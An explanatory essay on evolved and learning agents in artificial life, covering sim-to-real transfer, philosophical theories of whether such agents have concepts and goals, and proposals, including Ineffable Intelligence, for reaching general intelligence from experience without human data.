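Floreano and Keller chose experiments that had run at least partly on real robots, so we can't learn from their review how often transfer fails. Most of the robots also had a few simple sensors and moved on wheels or tracks over a flat floor, which is about the easiest case to simulate.

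### The Cyber Rodent

The Cyber Rodent, a 22 cm long robot that the neuroscientist Kenji Doya and colleagues built in Japan, is probably the closest physical counterpart to the survival worlds in earlier sections. It has two wheels, a camera, distance sensors and a magnetic jaw for grabbing the battery packs it recharges from. It "mates" by sending its genes to another robot over an infrared link.

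In one experiment, the robot received a reward for catching a battery pack. It began by sending random commands to its wheels and gradually learned to drive straight to the nearest pack. Its genes contained only settings for the learning process, such as how quickly to update its memory and how much to explore. Doya's team evolved these settings in simulation and then confirmed that they helped real robots learn. This gets around the reality gap because the robot learns the behaviour from its own wheels and camera, and only the learning settings have to transfer from simulation.

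Later experiments tied selection more closely to survival. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007) had many virtual agents take turns controlling each robot. An agent could reproduce only by mating, and its chance of having offspring depended on its energy at the time. Evolution shaped the reward functions, the learning settings and the rule for choosing between behaviours. They compared this method with ordinary selection in simulation, then transferred the results to two real robots.

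Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, kept their experiments in simulation because running hundreds of generations on hardware was infeasible. The 80 individuals in each generation lived for 288 seconds in groups of four, so four real robots would need 1.6 hours per generation. A thousand generations would take 67 days of continuous running, and all 70 experiments would take nearly 13 years.

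In nine of those 70 populations, two kinds of robot evolved together. "Foragers" headed for the battery when they could see both a battery and the back of another robot. "Trackers" with enough energy followed the other robot until it turned around and they could mate. In the population that Elfwing and Doya examined most closely, the mix was stable with about a quarter foragers. They note that behaviours from their earlier simulations had performed similarly on real robots, but the mixed colony never ran on them.

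### Walking and handling objects today

Roboticists now vary the simulator at random as a standard technique, called domain randomisation. By 2025, they routinely trained four-legged and humanoid robots to walk entirely in simulation, with thousands of copies practising at once under different friction, weights and motor strengths. They then ran the learned policy on a physical robot without further training. Handling objects has been harder to transfer because it depends on small contacts between fingers and things that slide, bend or roll. Some robot hands trained in simulation can turn objects in their fingers, but many of the more general systems for handling objects also learn from recordings of people controlling the robot, so they do not learn from scratch.

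The walking policies need no human examples, but they do need a designer's reward. A simple version is

$$r_t = -\,|v_t - v^*|^2 - c\,E_t$$

where $v_t$ is the robot's velocity, $v^*$ the velocity someone has asked for, $E_t$ the energy used and $c$ a small constant. Nothing in this formula would make the robot look for a charger when its battery is low. The evidence from walking robots therefore shows that complicated movement can cross the reality gap. It says little about whether wants, or ways of finding food, would cross with it. For those, the physical evidence still comes mainly from small wheeled robots like the Khepera and the Cyber Rodent.

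### Foraging without wheels

An agent on a grid moves one cell by choosing "forward", and a wheeled robot only has to run its motors. But an agent with joints must coordinate its whole body before it can benefit from knowing where the food is.

In one series of simulations with animals made of hinged blocks, forward movement evolved reliably within 20 generations, but only about 3% of 400 runs produced an animal that changed course depending on where the food was. The researchers had to evolve foraging in stages, starting each stage with copies of the best animal so far and making the food's position less predictable. An animal that could reach a first food item anywhere around it still reached a second only about a quarter of the time. Once the score stopped counting the first item, later animals learned to go from one item to the next.

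Changing the body in stages can also help. Discover's *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart—Like Animals* describes simulated robots whose bodies progressed from snake-like to salamander-like to dog-like. They evolved a solution much sooner than robots that were dog-like from the start and coped better with being pushed.

Hahm compared three bodies in the same simulated world, a flat plane with blocks of food. Agents could reproduce by themselves if they had enough energy, and the program added new ones whenever fewer than 50 were alive. The share of agents born to other agents therefore measures how far a population could support itself:

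| Body | Highest share born to other agents | Food eaten by the best agent | Longest line of births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled | 48% | about 5 blocks | 8 generations |
| Soft | 26% | about 4 blocks | 2 generations |
| Jointed | 5% | about 2 blocks | almost none |

The jointed agents did worst, even though Hahm had connected their sensors to their motors in advance and given them Hebbian learning, without which they hardly moved. The wheeled agents in this comparison had neither. Hahm suggests that soft bodies did better than jointed ones because they have a wide, flat base and absorb knocks, while jointed bodies tip over.

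No population in these experiments could support itself completely. Wheeled agents with Hebbian learning briefly reached 57% in a separate test, while wheeled agents without Hebbian learning never got above 10% on rough ground made of blocks. Each result is an average of only three two-hour runs, so the jointed agents might have improved with more time. But a physical jointed robot would also face the reality gap, the differences between simulation and the real world, which these simulated agents did not.

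### Is a physical body needed?

In *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence*, Doya and Taniguchi (2019) argue that artificial agents should learn to survive and reproduce before they take on tasks for people. They think robots must interact physically with their surroundings and with humans to build models of both. They also note that identical robots, unlike animals, can pool their experience or copy what one of them has learned.

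A policy receives only sensor readings, so if a simulator returned the same readings with the same probabilities after every possible sequence of actions, the policy would learn exactly what it would have learned in the real world. No simulator does this, but Jakobi's T-maze experiment suggests that a simulator only has to reproduce accurately whatever the behaviour depends on.

Jakobi's recipe works when someone knows in advance what the behaviour will be. Survival worlds are interesting largely because nobody knows this. In one of the predator–prey simulations that Floreano and Keller review, predators evolved to back up against a wall and wait. The prey drove into them because a predator's body reflects less infrared light than a white wall, so the prey's sensors detected it too late. The strategy could evolve only because the simulator included that difference in reflection. A designer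 who followed Jakobi's recipe and considered the difference irrelevant would have randomised it, and predators could not have learned to exploit it. The physical world includes all such details, and an agent there might find a use for any of them.

Real surroundings can also be very plain, though. The Cyber Rodents' arena was 2.5 metres wide and contained little besides batteries and other robots, so they had less to discover than they would in many simulated worlds. Doya and Taniguchi don't require a physical body either, since they count a software agent as surviving if people keep using it. An agent can learn to find food and avoid poison without a body. The stronger reason to build a robot is to test the behaviour, because running a robot on a real floor quickly shows which parts of its behaviour depended on mistakes in the simulator.

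## Do such agents have concepts and goals of their own?

Running a robot on a real floor shows how it behaves, but not whether it has a concept of poison or wants to avoid it. Agent B, from the first example, has a unit that switches on when there is a red item in its cell, and a negative weight from that unit to "eat". In the agent that learned about poison by the three-factor rule (L), this weight started at 0.2, and one poisonous meal lowered it to −0.3. If B's weight was −0.3 from the start and the two networks are otherwise identical, both agents will walk past the next red item.

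Several theories of meaning and goals nevertheless treat B and L differently, because they take into account how the weight got there.

### How a symbol gets its meaning

Suppose a programmer makes the screen show "poison" whenever B's red unit is on. The word means something to the programmer, but does anything in B mean poison to B? The psychologist Stevan Harnad asked this about programs that reason with symbols in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He compared them to a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. A program's symbols likewise connect only to other symbols, and people supply the meaning. A symbol is grounded if the system itself can pick out what it stands for.

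This question is narrower than whether the system understands anything. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad asked how internal symbols could have meaning, whether or not the system understands them. An agent might therefore have grounded states but no feelings, which a later section discusses.

Harnad's solution is to build symbols from sensory input. The system first needs a copy of what reaches its sensors, which lets it judge whether two things look alike. It then needs a detector that picks out only the features in that copy that distinguish, say, horses from everything else. A name attached to such a detector is a grounded symbol, and the system can combine it with others. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

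B's red unit is a detector of this kind, but it isn't a symbol because it doesn't combine with anything. B also does little of the detecting itself, since the simulator supplies a ready-made "red here" signal.

### Learning a category from names

In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad tested this idea with simulated mushroom foragers. A spotted top meant the forager should eat the mushroom, and a dark stalk meant it should mark the place. If a mushroom had both features, the forager should do both and come back later, because more would grow there. Three other features were irrelevant. The foragers also learned a call for each action.

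For 200 generations, every forager learned to eat and mark by trial and correction, which Cangelosi and Harnad call "toil". The researchers then doubled the foragers' lifespan so that they could also learn when to return. One group learned this from the mushrooms' features. The other could not see the features and had to learn from the calls for "eat" and "mark". The researchers call this "theft". The best thieves correctly returned to 54.7 mushrooms on average, and the best toilers to 44.1. When populations started with equal numbers of each, thieves replaced toilers within ten generations.

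Some of this advantage probably came from simpler input, because the calls left out the three irrelevant features. The experiment also doesn't show whether a thief could later recognise the right mushrooms by sight.

Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, tested recognition by sight with pictures:

1. Ten networks learned to sort pictures of horses, turtles, stripes and spots.
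2. They learned the four names, both by naming pictures and by repeating names they received as input.
3. Without any pictures, they learned that "horse" and "stripes" go with "zebra", and that "turtle" and "spots" go with "sportoise".
4. They saw striped horses and spotted turtles for the first time and had to name them.

Eight of the ten networks named both new animals correctly at least half the time. None of the ten control networks, which skipped step 2, did.

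A simplified network shows how a name can help with a picture. Suppose that after step 2 one hidden unit, $h_1$, switches on both for a picture of a horse and for the word "horse", while another, $h_2$, does the same for stripes. Step 3 can then produce this score from words alone:

$$s_{\text{zebra}} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.5$$

The two words together give a score of 0.5. A picture of a striped horse switches on the same two units, so it gets the same score, while a plain horse gets −0.5.

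Cangelosi and colleagues also report that the networks gave the correct name 83% of the time, compared with 7% for the controls. But the individual scores they print for the controls average about 36%. Four of the controls named every zebra correctly and no sportoise, as a network would if it called everything a zebra. The number of networks that could name both animals is therefore the better comparison.

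Even so, a network could have passed the test by attaching "zebra" to the shape of a horse and ignoring the stripes. Showing it a spotted horse would reveal this. The mushroom foragers did have to combine two names, because mushrooms that were only for eating or only for marking were not worth returning to. But they were not tested by sight, so neither experiment clearly shows a network combining two names and then recognising the result.

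These networks also got more help than they would have from survival alone. After each attempt, the program supplied the right action and the right name, and used the error to adjust the weights. Cangelosi and Harnad treat this as a stand-in for the consequences of eating the wrong thing. A forager might learn from a stomach ache not to eat a mushroom, but it wouldn't learn the call for "mark" that way.

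### Red, poison or energy loss?

Grounding connects a state to the world, but B's red unit is connected to several properties at once. It turns on for red items, which in B's world are also poisonous and lower energy, so it is unclear whether the unit means red, poisonous or energy-lowering.

If a unit that switches on near poison meant whatever switches it on, it could never be wrong, because a harmless green item that set it off through a faulty sensor would become part of its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reviews theories that solve this problem by appealing to function. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping made ancestral hearts useful, and a heart that fails still has that function. Similarly, a unit means poison if selection or learning kept it because it tracked poison, and it is wrong when it switches on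 and there is no poison.

The philosopher Fred Dretske began with the idea that a state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

in the surroundings where the agent lives. $R$ represents $C$ if evolution or learning gave $R$ control over some movement because $R$ indicated $C$. This is a strict requirement. If one red item in a hundred is harmless, B's red unit doesn't indicate poison at all.

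Ruth Millikan's theory allows for unreliable signals. She calls whatever uses a state its consumer, and holds that the state means what had to be true for that use to be beneficial. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive, which helps them only if there is danger, so the splash means danger even if most splashes are false alarms. In B's descendants, the consumer is the part of the network that controls eating. Not eating a red item helps only if the item is poisonous, so the red unit means poison.

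Karen Neander's theory gives a different answer because it bases meaning on what the sensor can respond to. B's network responds to colour and can't respond to poison as such. Selection can't have favoured an ability the network never had, so on this theory the unit means red.

Jerry Fodor objected that functions can't settle whether the unit represents red or poison. If all red things are poisonous, avoiding red things is exactly as useful as avoiding poisonous ones. The usual reply is that only some of a trait's effects explain why it spread. Hearts make a thumping noise, for example, but they spread because they pump blood. This reply doesn't help much with B's descendants, because every step contributed. The unit responded to red, so the agents avoided poison, kept their energy and had more offspring. Philosophers have debated the same problem for decades about frogs, which snap at small,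 dark, moving things that are usually food. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that none of the proposed solutions is convincing.

In a simulation, researchers can at least vary the candidates separately to see which one the behaviour depends on. Suppose red items become nourishing. B's descendants will keep avoiding them until selection changes the weight. L will also avoid them at first, but its choices involve some chance, so it will eventually eat one, and the learning rule will then raise the weight from −0.3 back to 0.2. L's behaviour therefore depends on whether items are poisonous, though it adjusts with a delay, while B's descendants respond to colour.

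An agent with the homeostatic reward described earlier would follow neither. If its set point is 50 and it has overeaten to 60, eating a poisonous item that removes 10 units earns it a reward of 100, so it can learn to eat poison when it is too full.

These tests don't settle the meaning by themselves. When B's descendants refuse nourishing red items, they could be correctly detecting red or mistakenly signalling poison. Dretske once proposed that a state has a definite meaning only if the agent can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. Suppose an agent learns that a certain smell, and later a certain shape, also goes with poison, and all these cues come to switch on the same unit. Poison is then what the cues have in common. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so the list of cues is finite. The proposal still works well as a test for simulated agents, because researchers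 can add a new cue and check whether it switches on the old unit.

Another philosopher, Paul Pietroski, argued against Millikan with imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation makes kimu enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that live in the valley, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state means something like "fewer snorf this way", even though a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag.

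Kanagawa and Doya's agents evolved to like the sight of pits because food built up around the pits, which makes these agents close to real kimu. Millikan's theory implies that their pit signal means food, while Neander's implies that it means a pit. If someone cleared the food away, newborn agents would presumably still head for the pits, so "pit" seems the better description of what they detect. The food explains why they evolved to like seeing pits.

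### Agents without a history

All these theories make meaning depend on the past. A well-known objection uses a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living person. This "Swampman" walks and talks like the original, and most people feel that it has thoughts, even though its brain has no history of selection or learning. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* names Millikan, Dretske, Neander and David Papineau among the philosophers whose theories conflict with this intuition.

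In artificial life, the whole first generation consists of Swampmen. B's weights were random, and no ancestor of B ever avoided poison, so on a strict reading of these theories, B's red unit meant nothing. B's first child inherited the same weight from a parent that had survived because of it, so the child's red unit does mean something, and can misrepresent, even if the two networks are identical. Some of Charterton and colleagues' agents reached their target score in the first generation, so they foraged competently with states that, on this view, meant nothing.

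Defenders can accept this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they usually aim to discover what meaning really is, as chemists discovered what water is, so their theories may overrule everyday intuitions. But this makes the theories less useful for predicting behaviour. Someone who knows B's weights and surroundings can predict what it will do next without knowing its ancestry. History is more useful for explaining why so many later agents have the same weight, and for deciding what counts as an error.

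### Is avoiding poison the agent's goal?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and goals if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance and applied it even to thermostats. It adds very little for B, because the rule "if red, don't eat" predicts the same behaviour without mentioning a goal. The intentional stance is more useful when an agent reaches the same result in many different ways, because listing its separate responses would take much longer than stating its goal.

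An agent's behaviour may look more purposeful than it is. In *A Long Term Proposal to Simulate Consciousness in Artificial Life*, Horton, Francis and Sußenburger describe simulated "bugs" that die when their energy reaches zero. They write that successful bugs become motivated to find food, "or at least they act like they are motivated". On Dennett's view, once the pattern in the bugs' behaviour is clear, there is no further fact to discover about whether they are motivated. Other accounts hold that motivation requires more than a pattern of behaviour.

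On Dretske's account, an agent does something for a reason only if it learned to do it, so L avoids red for a reason and B doesn't. B's descendants avoid red because agents without the right weight died out. That explains why the population contains agents that avoid red, but not why any particular one does. In the same way, a club's rule of admitting only swimmers explains why all its members can swim, but not how any of them learned. L avoids red because red things poisoned it, so the link between red and poison helps to explain L's own behaviour.

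Dretske also treated a desire as, roughly, a state that makes some outcome rewarding. By that definition, an inherited reward function gives an agent its desires, and the agent learns how to satisfy them. The desires need not be good for the agent. On this account, Kanagawa and Doya's agents that evolved a positive reward for poison wanted it.

Researchers in the enactive tradition, including Ezequiel Di Paolo, Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke, think that an agent has goals of its own only if it keeps itself in existence, and that neither prediction nor learning is enough. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own membrane and chemistry, and falls apart if it stops, so food is good for the cell whether or not anyone is watching. Di Paolo adds that the agent must notice when it is getting close to its limits and act before it reaches them.

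Simulated foragers satisfy Di Paolo's additional condition more easily than the basic one. An agent that looks for food when its energy is low is acting before it reaches a limit. But its energy is a number, and its network doesn't depend on that number in the way a cell depends on its chemistry. The agent "dies" because the program removes it when its energy reaches zero. Without that rule, its network would keep working at zero energy.

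The accounts can therefore disagree about the same avoidance of poison:

| Agent | Does a state mean poison (Millikan)? | Does learning explain the avoidance (Dretske)? | Does the agent sustain itself (Di Paolo)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | No | No | No |
| B's descendants | Yes | No | No |
| L, with an evolved learning rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| A bacterium that swims away from poison | Yes | No | Yes |

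Dennett's test would give much the same answer for all four, because they behave alike. The enactive account is right that nothing in these simulations is at stake for an agent in the way that staying alive is for a bacterium, but it is less clear that having a goal requires such a stake. A person can care about finishing a crossword, which has nothing to do with staying alive, although enactivists would answer that only a living being could come to care about crosswords.

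### Explaining robots without representations

The roboticist Inman Harvey, in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, thinks it is a mistake to ask what the red unit represents. In his view, representation involves somebody using a symbol to stand for an object when communicating with somebody else. Inside a neural network there is nobody to send or receive anything. An observer can divide the network into modules and treat them as communicating, but another observer could divide it differently and find different representations.

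Harvey compares a brain to a clock, which can run fast even though no cog or spring in it is in a state of "running fast". He also points out that an astronomer can calculate when the next eclipse will happen without the moon calculating anything. Likewise, a program that predicts an animal's movements need not resemble anything in the animal's brain.

He therefore wants two separate descriptions of a robot. One covers its behaviour and can mention goals and fears. The other covers its mechanism and lists physical quantities $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with a rule for how each one changes:

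$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

A purely physical description of a robot should not use words like "representation". Even labelling an infrared sensor's output "distance to wall" is a mistake, because the reading also depends on the room's lighting and the wall's material. If a robot described this way still behaves as though it has goals, then goal-directed behaviour requires no extra mental ingredient.

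One of Harvey's examples is an experiment by Di Paolo, inspired by people who adapt to glasses that turn their view upside down. Simulated robots evolved to approach a light, and connections in their networks changed whenever a unit's activity left a set range. When Di Paolo swapped their left and right sensors, the robots at first moved away from the light, but after a long time they began to approach it again. They had never encountered swapped sensors during their evolution. Harvey reports that analyses of evolved networks typically find no planning module and nothing that obviously represents outside objects.

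The agents that walked inland to eat support part of this argument. If their falling water store determined when they turned back, anyone looking for a representation of the journey in their networks would miss a cause that was in the body. *Friends Reunited?* describes this kind of case as one of two challenges that evolved robots still pose to explanations based on inner representations. The other arises when the parts of a system influence each other so continuously that it is hard to give any one a separate role.

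The argument is weaker against the command neurons that switched agents between searching and grazing, especially in the agent where no other hidden neuron mattered. The division between "command neuron" and "everything else" is a real feature of that network. In Millikan's theory, the missing sender and receiver can also be two parts of a network that evolved together, with no person involved. Harvey is right that a label doesn't explain anything by itself, but a label is useful when it correctly predicts how changing a state will change behaviour.

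### Designers, simulated food and thermostats

A sceptic might say that any goals these agents have belong to the designer, who decided that green is food and red is poison. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) raises this objection about robots that learn to communicate. The robots' goal is "communicative success", but programmers decide what counts as success and find the settings that produce it. The objection applies to Cangelosi and Harnad's foragers, since the program gave them the right answers.

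The objection that an agent's goals and concepts really belong to its designer is less convincing for agents that only have to survive. Animals don't choose what nourishes them either, and although people bred sheepdogs to herd, the dogs themselves want to do it. L would still avoid the poisonous colour if everyone forgot which one it was, but the numbers in a payroll program would no longer represent wages if everyone forgot what they meant. Evolved rewards are even further from the designer's intentions. For example, Kanagawa and Doya's agents evolved to find moving and pits rewarding, which nobody had specified.

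Another objection in the same critique is that "a model of lactation does not produce milk". By this reasoning, simulated food feeds nobody and simulated hunger isn't a need. But a simulated calculator really adds, although a simulated storm makes nothing wet. If meaning depends on information and a history of selection, a simulation can contain it, because the computer really copies some networks and deletes others based on what they did. If meaning depends on metabolism, a simulation contains only a model of it. The objection is therefore strongest for people who already accept the enactive account.

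The objection still partly applies to robots that recharge from real batteries, such as the Cyber Rodent. Such a robot does stop without electricity, but its body stays intact and someone can restart it later.

A thermostat also keeps a variable within bounds, and Harnad uses one to show how little this proves. We can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the rule isn't written anywhere inside it, and almost anything behaves in accordance with some rule. B is hardly more than a thermostat, since it has one sensor and one fixed response.

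### Four tests for concepts and goals

Concepts and goals can be a matter of degree, so it makes sense to look for several abilities that agents can have to varying extents. Four useful ones are reusing a state in a new task, combining it with other states, pursuing a result flexibly, and revising what the agent has learned or wants. B and a thermostat have none of these abilities.

If an agent's internal state is a concept of poison, it should be useful for more than deciding whether to eat. For example, the agent might lead an enemy towards poisonous items. Experiments provide only partial evidence of such reuse. The closest evidence comes from the blind navigators, whose memories helped a second agent, but the researchers had trained that agent to use them. The hide-and-seek agents' long practice at building shelters gave them no advantage in a similar building task.

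An agent that can combine concepts such as "red" and "spotted" should be able to learn that only red, spotted things are poisonous without tasting every kind of item. The zebra networks come closest, along with a simulated robot that Cangelosi (2006) taught basic actions by imitation and then more complex ones by verbal instruction. These systems all learned from names or demonstrations that people supplied. Cangelosi and Parisi's mushroom signals evolved without a teacher but did not combine into descriptions. None of the experiments covered so far clearly shows this ability in agents that learned from survival alone.

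An agent with a goal should find another way to reach it when the usual way fails. Simple agents do better on this test. Di Paolo's robots recovered after their sensors were swapped. When food was moved, the foragers that had command neurons but no position sensor followed it to its new place. The behaviour of those with a position sensor seems to have depended more on the place than on the food.

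Many agents can change what they do when the world changes, but it is harder for them to change what they want. Stanley and colleagues' robots stopped eating after one poisonous item, and L would eventually start eating red items again if they became nourishing. But Kanagawa and Doya's agents kept the same reward function for life, and Bailey's creatures changed theirs only for their offspring. A homeostatic agent's set points stay where evolution or a designer put them. An agent that learned during its own life to stop wanting something harmful would be doing something none of these agents do.

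## Could this route reach general intelligence without human data?

Agents that learned from survival alone can find food, follow it when it moves and sometimes signal to one another. That is far short of *general intelligence*, which roughly means matching people at most mental tasks. Even so, several well-known researchers think agents could reach it without human data, and by April 2026 one company had raised $1.1 billion to try.

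This route raises three separate questions: whether it could reach general intelligence, whether anyone can afford it, and whether it would beat starting from human text. Good evidence on one can be nearly useless for answering another.

### Why leave out human data?

Human minds evolved from ancestors that had nothing intelligent to copy. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) concludes that letting an algorithm learn as much as possible is the only approach certain to work, because "it already has". EQT Ventures, which backs the company, makes the same argument, describing agents that acted in the world "with survival as the feedback" until some had minds that could discover mathematics.

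Survival didn't produce mathematics directly, though. People have had brains much like ours for well over 100,000 years but have written mathematics for only about 5,000. Evolution made a brain that can learn mathematics from other people, and nobody raised alone would get as far as calculus. A system without human data would have to repeat that cultural history as well as biological evolution, but copying between agents might make the cultural part much faster.

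The best evidence from machines comes from board games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned by studying games between people, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. A later program, MuZero, started without knowing the rules, according to Kahn's *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026).

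How much did dropping the human games help? Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, report that a version called AlphaGo Zero, which never saw them, raised the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. A player rated $\Delta$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

so with a gap of 1,300 points, the older program would win about one game in 1,800. But DeepMind had also built an intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, which started from human games and still reached about 4,860. Most of the gain therefore came from better networks and training. Leaving out the human games can explain at most the last few hundred points.

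There is also a more general argument against imitation. A model that learns by imitation adjusts its policy $\pi$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,a \sim \text{human}}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid x)\big]$$

and the minimum is where $\pi$ chooses each action exactly as often as people do. Suppose that in some position the winning move is one that good players choose once in 10,000 games. A perfect imitator also chooses it once in 10,000 games, while reinforcement learning makes the move more probable each time it wins. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee looked like a mistake to the human commentators and turned out to be key to winning. Kahn points out that human raters might have given such a move a thumbs-down, so training on their opinions would have discouraged it.

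The limit is softer than the formula suggests, because a model that imitates millions of people can combine things that no single person knows.

### Proposals for getting there

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the best-known case for this route in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI developers are running out of human data good enough to improve a strong model, and they want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Such an agent would have one long stream of experience instead of many short conversations. It would use sensors and instruments as well as text, and plan with a world model that it keeps correcting.

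Its rewards would come from measurable results. A health assistant, for example, would learn from its user's body and not from an expert's opinion of its advice. A much simplified reward might be

$$r_t = w_1\,\text{sleep}_t + w_2\,\text{steps}_t - w_3\,\text{resting heart rate}_t$$

where another network sets the weights $w_i$ to suit what the user asked for, and changes them if the user is unhappy with the results.

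Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn more from experience, which does not mean learning without human data. They note that the two can overlap, since a dog learns entirely from experience and much of its experience is of people. One of their main examples, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. It went on to earn a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also concede that agents trained in simulators "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems, which is why most of the field moved to language models.

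Clune wants to automate more of the process with an "AI-generating algorithm", which would search for the network's structure, its learning rules, and the worlds it learns in. Several experiments in earlier sections did a little of the first two, for example by letting evolution set the speed of Hebbian learning. Clune considers the worlds the hardest part. Self-play improves the opponents but doesn't change the game, so an agent that only plays virtual football won't learn to write poetry or do science, however long it trains.

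Selecting directly for intelligence wouldn't work either. If bacteria were given IQ tests, they would all score zero, leaving no basis for choosing which to breed. This is the bootstrap problem again. Selecting for a score can also lead in the wrong direction. Rewarding engineers for ovens that heat food slightly faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. Clune's team therefore built POET, an algorithm that invents obstacle courses while it trains simulated walkers to cross them. It keeps courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, and lets a walker from one course try another.

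Clune thought in 2019 that this path would probably reach general AI before hand-built systems did, though he was highly uncertain. Much of the argument rests on the trend of learned systems replacing hand-designed ones, as happened in computer vision after 2012. But those vision systems learned from photographs people had taken and labelled. The trend is good evidence for learning over hand design, but it doesn't favor agents that start from scratch over language models.

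The proposal closest to the survival worlds in this field is Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues (2021), in *The Ecosystem Path to AGI*. General intelligence evolved in an ecosystem, they reason, so researchers should simulate ecosystems and make them gradually richer, much as Wilson suggested with the animats. In their simulator, Ecotwin, an animal has three networks. Its "happiness" and policy networks work like the evaluation and action networks in Ackley and Littman's world. The third network holds reflexes, which can overrule the policy. For eating, the rule is

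$$\text{eat if } y + z > 0$$

where $z$ is 1 if the policy chooses to eat and 0 otherwise, and $y$ is 1, 0 or −1 if the reflexes force eating, allow it or block it.

In one test, simulated goats found green grass that was good for them, yellow grass that was bad and red grass that killed them. A gene for refusing red grass came to dominate the population. A gene for refusing yellow grass had no clear advantage over one that did nothing, presumably because goats could learn to avoid it themselves. Goats with a gene for refusing green grass kept dying out and reappearing through mutation.

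These results make sense, but they are a very small step towards general intelligence. The other two tests reproduced population cycles in wolves and deer and the daily migration of tiny crustaceans called copepods, both of which biologists already knew about. The copepods' happiness depended partly on light, which makes it less surprising that they moved up and down with the sun.

### A billion dollars for a superlearner

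Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. In an April interview with WIRED, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compared human data to a fossil fuel and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable one. By then Ineffable had raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, calls the funding the largest seed investment ever in Europe.

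Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner", which would discover everything from basic movement to new science from its own experience. Huang and Lin, whose firm Sequoia co-led the investment, describe the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." Silver told WIRED that agents would learn inside simulations to achieve goals and work together. In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

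The company has disclosed much less about the simulations. WIRED found Silver "cagey" about what they might look like. Lightspeed, another investor, mentions "engineering environments" on its page *Ineffable Intelligence*, which could mean virtual workshops where agents design things or just be loose wording. When the company hired six senior people in September, it confirmed their names to Kahn but declined to comment further.

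Outsiders don't know what the agents will be rewarded for, how large their networks are or whether any have learned something impressive yet. It is also unclear whether the agents will have to survive. EQT Ventures mentions survival to describe evolution, and an agent could learn from simulated engineering without needing to eat.

Huang and Lin write of "a world built to teach" the agent, and such a world contains its builders' ideas about what is worth learning. If Ineffable used a language model to write its simulations, human text would indirectly shape the agents. There is no public information about whether it does.

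### What would it cost to rerun evolution?

Evolution produced general intelligence without examples to copy, so this route is possible, assuming a computer can do what a brain does. But it may take far more computation than these experiments used. The largest population described earlier had some 60,000 agents, while Earth has about $10^{19}$ insects. Larger worlds also made the agents' behaviour more reliable without clearly making it more complex.

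Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the relevant part of evolution in one year. They left out everything before nervous systems, since an engineer with electricity doesn't need to reinvent the cell. The rest is a count of neurons:

1. Give each of the $10^{19}$ insects the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, for a total of $10^{24}$.
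2. Multiply by ten to cover all other animals, which makes $10^{25}$.
3. Multiply by $10^9$, because a billion years has to fit into one.
4. Multiply by the operations per second it takes to simulate one neuron, from about 1 in a very abstract model to about $10^{10}$ in a very detailed one.

This gives between $10^{34}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second. (The paper lists the lower end as $10^{31}$, but its inputs seem to imply a figure a thousand times higher.) A million modern AI chips, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, would provide $10^{21}$.

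A designer could skip much of this work. Evolution wasn't trying to produce intelligence. It spent a lot of selection on things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding such waste would save many orders of magnitude, but that for all anyone knows it could be 5, 10 or 25. Here is how long the million chips would take in each case:

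| Work avoided | If evolution needs $10^{31}$ | If it needs $10^{34}$ | If it needs $10^{44}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of $10^5$ | 100,000 years | 100 million years | $10^{18}$ years |
| Factor of $10^{10}$ | 1 year | 1,000 years | $10^{13}$ years |
| Factor of $10^{25}$ | Under a second | Under a second | 4 days |

An estimate that runs from under a second to far longer than the age of the universe is too wide to guide a decision about whether to invest. It does show that simply copying evolution is impractical, and that this route could work only if people can skip enough of it.

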